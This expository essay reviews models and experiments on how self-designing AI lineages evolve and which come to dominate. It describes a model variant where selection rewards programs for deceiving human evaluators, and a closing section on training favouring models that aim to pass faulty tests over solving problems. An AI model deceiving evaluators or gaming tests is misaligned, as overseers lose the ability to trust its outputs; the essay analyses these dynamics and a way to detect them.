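Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that design their own successors. A program's own success may then be a poor guide to how its descendants will do. The possible programs form an infinite tree, in which each has one parent and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. Two quantities determine what happens:

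- *Q* gives the probability that a program will design each possible successor. It follows from how the program works, and people don't control it.
- *f*, the program's fitness, is the amount of computing resources that people allocate to its descendants.

Suppose ten copies of a program each have a fitness of 2, and the program designs successor X three quarters of the time and successor Y the rest. The next generation has 20 programs, 15 X and 5 Y. If X has a fitness of 1 and Y a fitness of 3, the generation after that has 15 + 15 = 30 programs. The total grows by a factor of 1.5 in this second step, which is the mean fitness of the 20 programs. Over both steps the lineage triples, growing by an average factor of √3, or about 1.73, per generation.

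The lineage exponent extends this average over an unlimited future:

*g = lim Z(t)^(1/t)*, where the limit is taken as *t* grows without end.

*Z(t)* is the number of descendants per starting copy after *t* generations. The calculation takes the arithmetic mean of fitness within each generation and the geometric mean across generations. The result is close to Pence and Ramsey's *F*, with programs in place of organisms.

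This model allows fitness to fall in every generation, as it would if every program designed a single successor slightly less fit than itself. Fisher's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that offspring keep their parents' fitness.

Strong mutation can have a similar effect in organisms. Harris gives a formula for populations clustered around a fitness peak. With two traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation supports long-run growth of 0.76 per generation, because mutation carries most offspring off it. A peak of height 1.2 that is ten times as wide supports growth of 1.09. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments on viruses that support it.

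### The late starter

The exponent can differ from present growth. In an invented example, lineage A grows 1.5-fold every generation. Lineage B stays level for three generations, perhaps because its programs are building better tools for designing successors, and then doubles every generation.

| Generation | Size of A | Size of B | B's share | B's average growth so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 1 | 23% | 1.00 |
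| 7 | 17.1 | 16 | 48% | 1.49 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 32 | 56% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 131,072 | 98% | 1.80 |

A's exponent is 1.5 and B's is 2, although B's average growth never quite reaches 2. By Harris's takeover criterion, the lineage with the higher exponent, B, ends up with almost the whole population. Once B is doubling, its size relative to A's rises by a third every generation, so A's share shrinks towards zero.

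At generation 3, a forecaster relying on growth so far would have picked A, much as a biologist competing Woods and colleagues' bacteria against each other would have picked the eventual losers. The exponent gives the right answer here because we stipulated B's future in the example.

### Can anyone know the exponent in advance?

The limit doesn't depend on any finite stretch of history. If B stopped doubling at generation 30 and grew 1.4-fold ever after, its exponent would be 1.4 and A would eventually win, even though B's first 30 generations would be the same. A record of past growth, however long, therefore can't establish an exponent without an assumption about future growth.

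Some lineages don't have an exponent. Harris describes one whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2, with each period long enough to outweigh all the earlier ones combined, so its average growth keeps oscillating and never settles. Two lineages can also have equal exponents even though one dies out, because the exponent doesn't capture differences that grow more slowly than exponentially.

Exponents calculated from the complete history would measure the same outcome they are meant to explain. The takeover criterion would then mean only that a lineage that grows faster in the long run ends up larger. Like Fisher's theorem, it is still useful, because forecasters can use it to focus on the successors that a model is likely to design.

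A developer could investigate those successors by running a program many times and testing what it designs. This gives advance information about the next generation or two, but the number of tests soon becomes unmanageable. If each program produced ten designs, the fifth generation alone would require testing 100,000 programs. Later programs may also design successors in ways that can't be predicted from the first.

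Under extra conditions, however, Harris can bound an exponent without knowing the full tree. One condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Long-run growth is then at least *η* times the highest fitness the lineage can reach. If that fitness is 2, this lower bound is 1.8 when *η* is 0.9, but a nearly useless 0.2 when *η* is 0.1.

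A stronger condition, which Harris calls *η*-locking, gives every program a probability of at least *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only copies itself. If fitness also has a ceiling, mean fitness rises towards it, because the best locked copies outgrow everything else. Without a ceiling, newly designed programs can be so fit that they outnumber the older locked copies, even though many of their own offspring are useless. A large share of the population may then repeatedly have low fitness.

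Locking also suggests a way to forecast a takeover. Suppose people commit never to give lineage A's programs a fitness above 1.5, and lineage B already contains a program with a fitness of 2 that makes locked copies. A's exponent can't exceed 1.5 and B's can't be less than 2, so B must take over, whatever else either lineage designs. This holds even though computing resources can't double forever, because shares depend only on the ratio between the two allocations. The forecast does depend on people keeping their commitment.

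Harris's guarantee is also weaker in a real population than in the model, where programs can exist in arbitrarily small amounts. For example, a design with a fitness of 2 might arise once in a million attempts, among locked copies with a fitness of 1.5. In the model, one millionth of a unit of the design appears at once and overtakes the locked copies after about 48 generations. In a real population, a developer who tries 1,000 designs per generation would wait about 1,000 generations on average for the design to appear.

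The circularity objection applies to only one of Harris's two descriptions of fitness. His formal model defines fitness as the resources that people allocate, and he suggests that they could base the allocation on how well programs perform assigned tasks. When people select programs this way, as breeders do, the test score can explain the allocation. In his discussion, Harris instead calls fitness "the number of descendants a program has", which can't explain why the program has that many.

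People may also reward a quality by mistake. In another version of the model, fitness is the sum of a program's real ability and its skill at deceiving human evaluators, and programs pass on each independently. If ability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, selection under *η*-locking pushes both to their maximum, because fitness reaches 2 only when both are at their maximum. Harris concludes that automated tests might remove the pressure to deceive people, although programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

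### Models that train their own successors

Hintze built a small version of such a process. Each model's genome is a short program that trains a tiny neural network to reproduce the program's own text. The network then writes the genomes of the next generation, and its mistakes are mutations.

In the main experiment, each of 100 models could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. Training the first model's network took 15.6 trillion, and producing each offspring took another 1 trillion, so it could produce 24. Hintze assigned no fitness values. Over 16 generations, the proportion of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent, and two mutations spread to every working model.

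The first of these mutations increased the compute needed for training to 18.5 trillion operations, so its carrier could produce only 21 offspring. But 12 of them were exact copies, compared with 2 of the original model's 24. Someone who had ranked the models by training compute would have expected the mutation to disappear.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents solely in proportion to how quickly they trained. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population went extinct one generation later.

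For two longer experiments, each following a single line of descent, Hintze wrote down a fitness formula beforehand:

*F = A² / C*

*A* is the fraction of a model's test offspring that can themselves produce a working model, and *C* is the average cost of training. Suppose one model has 5 working offspring out of 6 at a cost of 20, and another has 3 out of 6 at a cost of 5. Their fitnesses are 0.035 and 0.05, so the second model is fitter because its lower training cost outweighs its lower accuracy. At each step, a program measured two offspring in this way and kept the fitter one. One lineage cut its training cost by a factor of more than 20,000.

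Fixing the formula in advance prevents an experimenter from changing the definition to suit the winner. But the value of *A* still comes from counting offspring, which makes *F* an earlier-outcome measure, like a one-day race between bacteria. A third line had a more independent measure. Its genome contained 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game of catching falling blocks. Fitness was the player's score, which the computer could calculate from the letters without counting offspring. The line reached a perfect score in 107 steps, so the measure guided selection well. In an open environment, however, nothing would reward skill at catching blocks.

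Hintze also let models copy and mutate their weights directly, in 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated, but in 12 populations nearly every working model had a mutation that switched off further mutation. These models spread because their offspring carried no new fatal errors. They resemble Harris's locked copies, except that they locked in a poor result. No population came near a perfect score in the block game, and the 12 that had stopped mutating could no longer improve.

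### When rivals can learn

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adjust to a sudden change. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions, and in each generation only one of them allows it to reproduce. The fastest-growing lineage divides its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. Any other lineage grows more slowly, by an amount equal to its divergence from those proportions, as a plant with the wrong mix of seeds does.

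At the start of the simulation, the first action's success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new best mix, and the rest have the old one. Lo and Zhao measured how long the population took to eliminate 99 per cent of its shortfall in growth.

| Mechanism | How the poorly adapted lineage changes | Average generations needed |
|---|---|---|
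| Darwinian | It doesn't change, and the better lineage replaces it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It first tries one variant, which closes up to half of the gap, and then learns | 6.2 |

Trying ten variants and keeping the best reduces the last figure to 3.9. This ranking assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and that an evaluator can always tell which is best. It also depends on how fast learning is. In this example, if learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation, Darwinian selection would be faster in the long run.

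In the Darwinian case, the lineage that was right from the start takes over, but in the Lamarckian case the other lineage catches up so quickly that the better one's share typically rises only from 1 to about 1.5 in 10,000. Someone who measured both lineages perfectly on the first day and predicted that the fitter one would dominate would then be wrong. An AI developer with a superior method could likewise fail to dominate if everyone else soon learns to imitate it.

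Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose it rewards a 55:45 mix when 60:40 is best. The learning lineage's scores keep improving as it settles on 55:45, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. The lineage with the correct mix then grows about 0.5 per cent faster per generation. Starting from 1 in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. Until then, anyone forecasting from evaluation scores or population shares would pick the wrong eventual winner.

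### Evidence from real models

These models show how dominance could arise, but not which early measurements predict it among the systems that people use. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) collected 935 experiments from 161 publications in which researchers removed or changed part of an AI system, and treated the resulting change in benchmark performance as an effect on fitness. Removing a whole component worsened performance in 68 per cent of cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent.

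Spiro argues that the pattern resembles the effects of mutations in organisms, but the evidence is weak. He reconstructed the biological data from published summaries. The proportion of improvements also depends heavily on how he collected the AI data. It was zero among the 140 experiments gathered by hand and 15.3 per cent among the 795 that a language model extracted. More importantly for forecasting, none of his results compares a component's measured benefit with how many later systems adopted it.

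Spiro also counted 125 named architectures (basic designs) introduced between 2012 and 2024, and fitted a curve that levels off at about 142. The fit is very close, but a running total can only rise, which makes a close fit easier. A curve with a ceiling also fitted the early fitness gains of Lenski's bacteria, but it underestimated the later gains. Even if Spiro's curve holds, it forecasts how many designs will appear, not which will dominate.

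A better test would record measurements when models come out and count their descendants later. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has some of the data. It shows download counts, and many model pages name the model that the developer started from. Suppose a researcher ranks ten new models by benchmark score and checks a year later which three have the most fine-tuned descendants. If only one of those three was among the three highest scorers, the benchmark did about as well as chance, which would pick 0.9 of them on average. If two were among the three most downloaded in their first week, downloads may be the better predictor, although ten models are too few to be sure. But downloads are themselves an early outcome, and they might predict later use only because popular models are easier to find. The records would also miss much of the distillation and borrowing of ideas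 between lineages.

### When different motives earn the same reward

A forecaster may also want to know what a dominant model will be like. Developers often train models by rewarding successful behaviour. This is a kind of selection within training, although it adjusts weights instead of copying whole models. A model trained this way might write code because it aims to solve the user's problem or because it aims to pass the automatic tests. If the tests are accurate, both aims produce the same code and earn the same reward.

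By analogy with the recursion in the moth example, if 90 per cent of the tendencies in training favour solving the problem and 10 per cent favour passing the tests, and both earn the same reward, the shares remain 90 and 10. Fitness doesn't explain those shares and can't be used to predict which aim the finished model will have. That depends on what the model had learned before and which aim training produces more easily.

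Faulty tests would reward the two aims differently. If a tenth of the tests accept only wrong answers, a model that aims to pass earns full reward, while one that aims to solve the problem earns 90 per cent of it. On the same arithmetic, the first aim would become as common as the second after about 21 rounds. A developer who knew how many tests were faulty could predict the direction of this change before training. With accurate tests, she would have to distinguish the aims another way, for example by giving the trained model a faulty test and seeing whether it points out the fault or writes the wrong answer.
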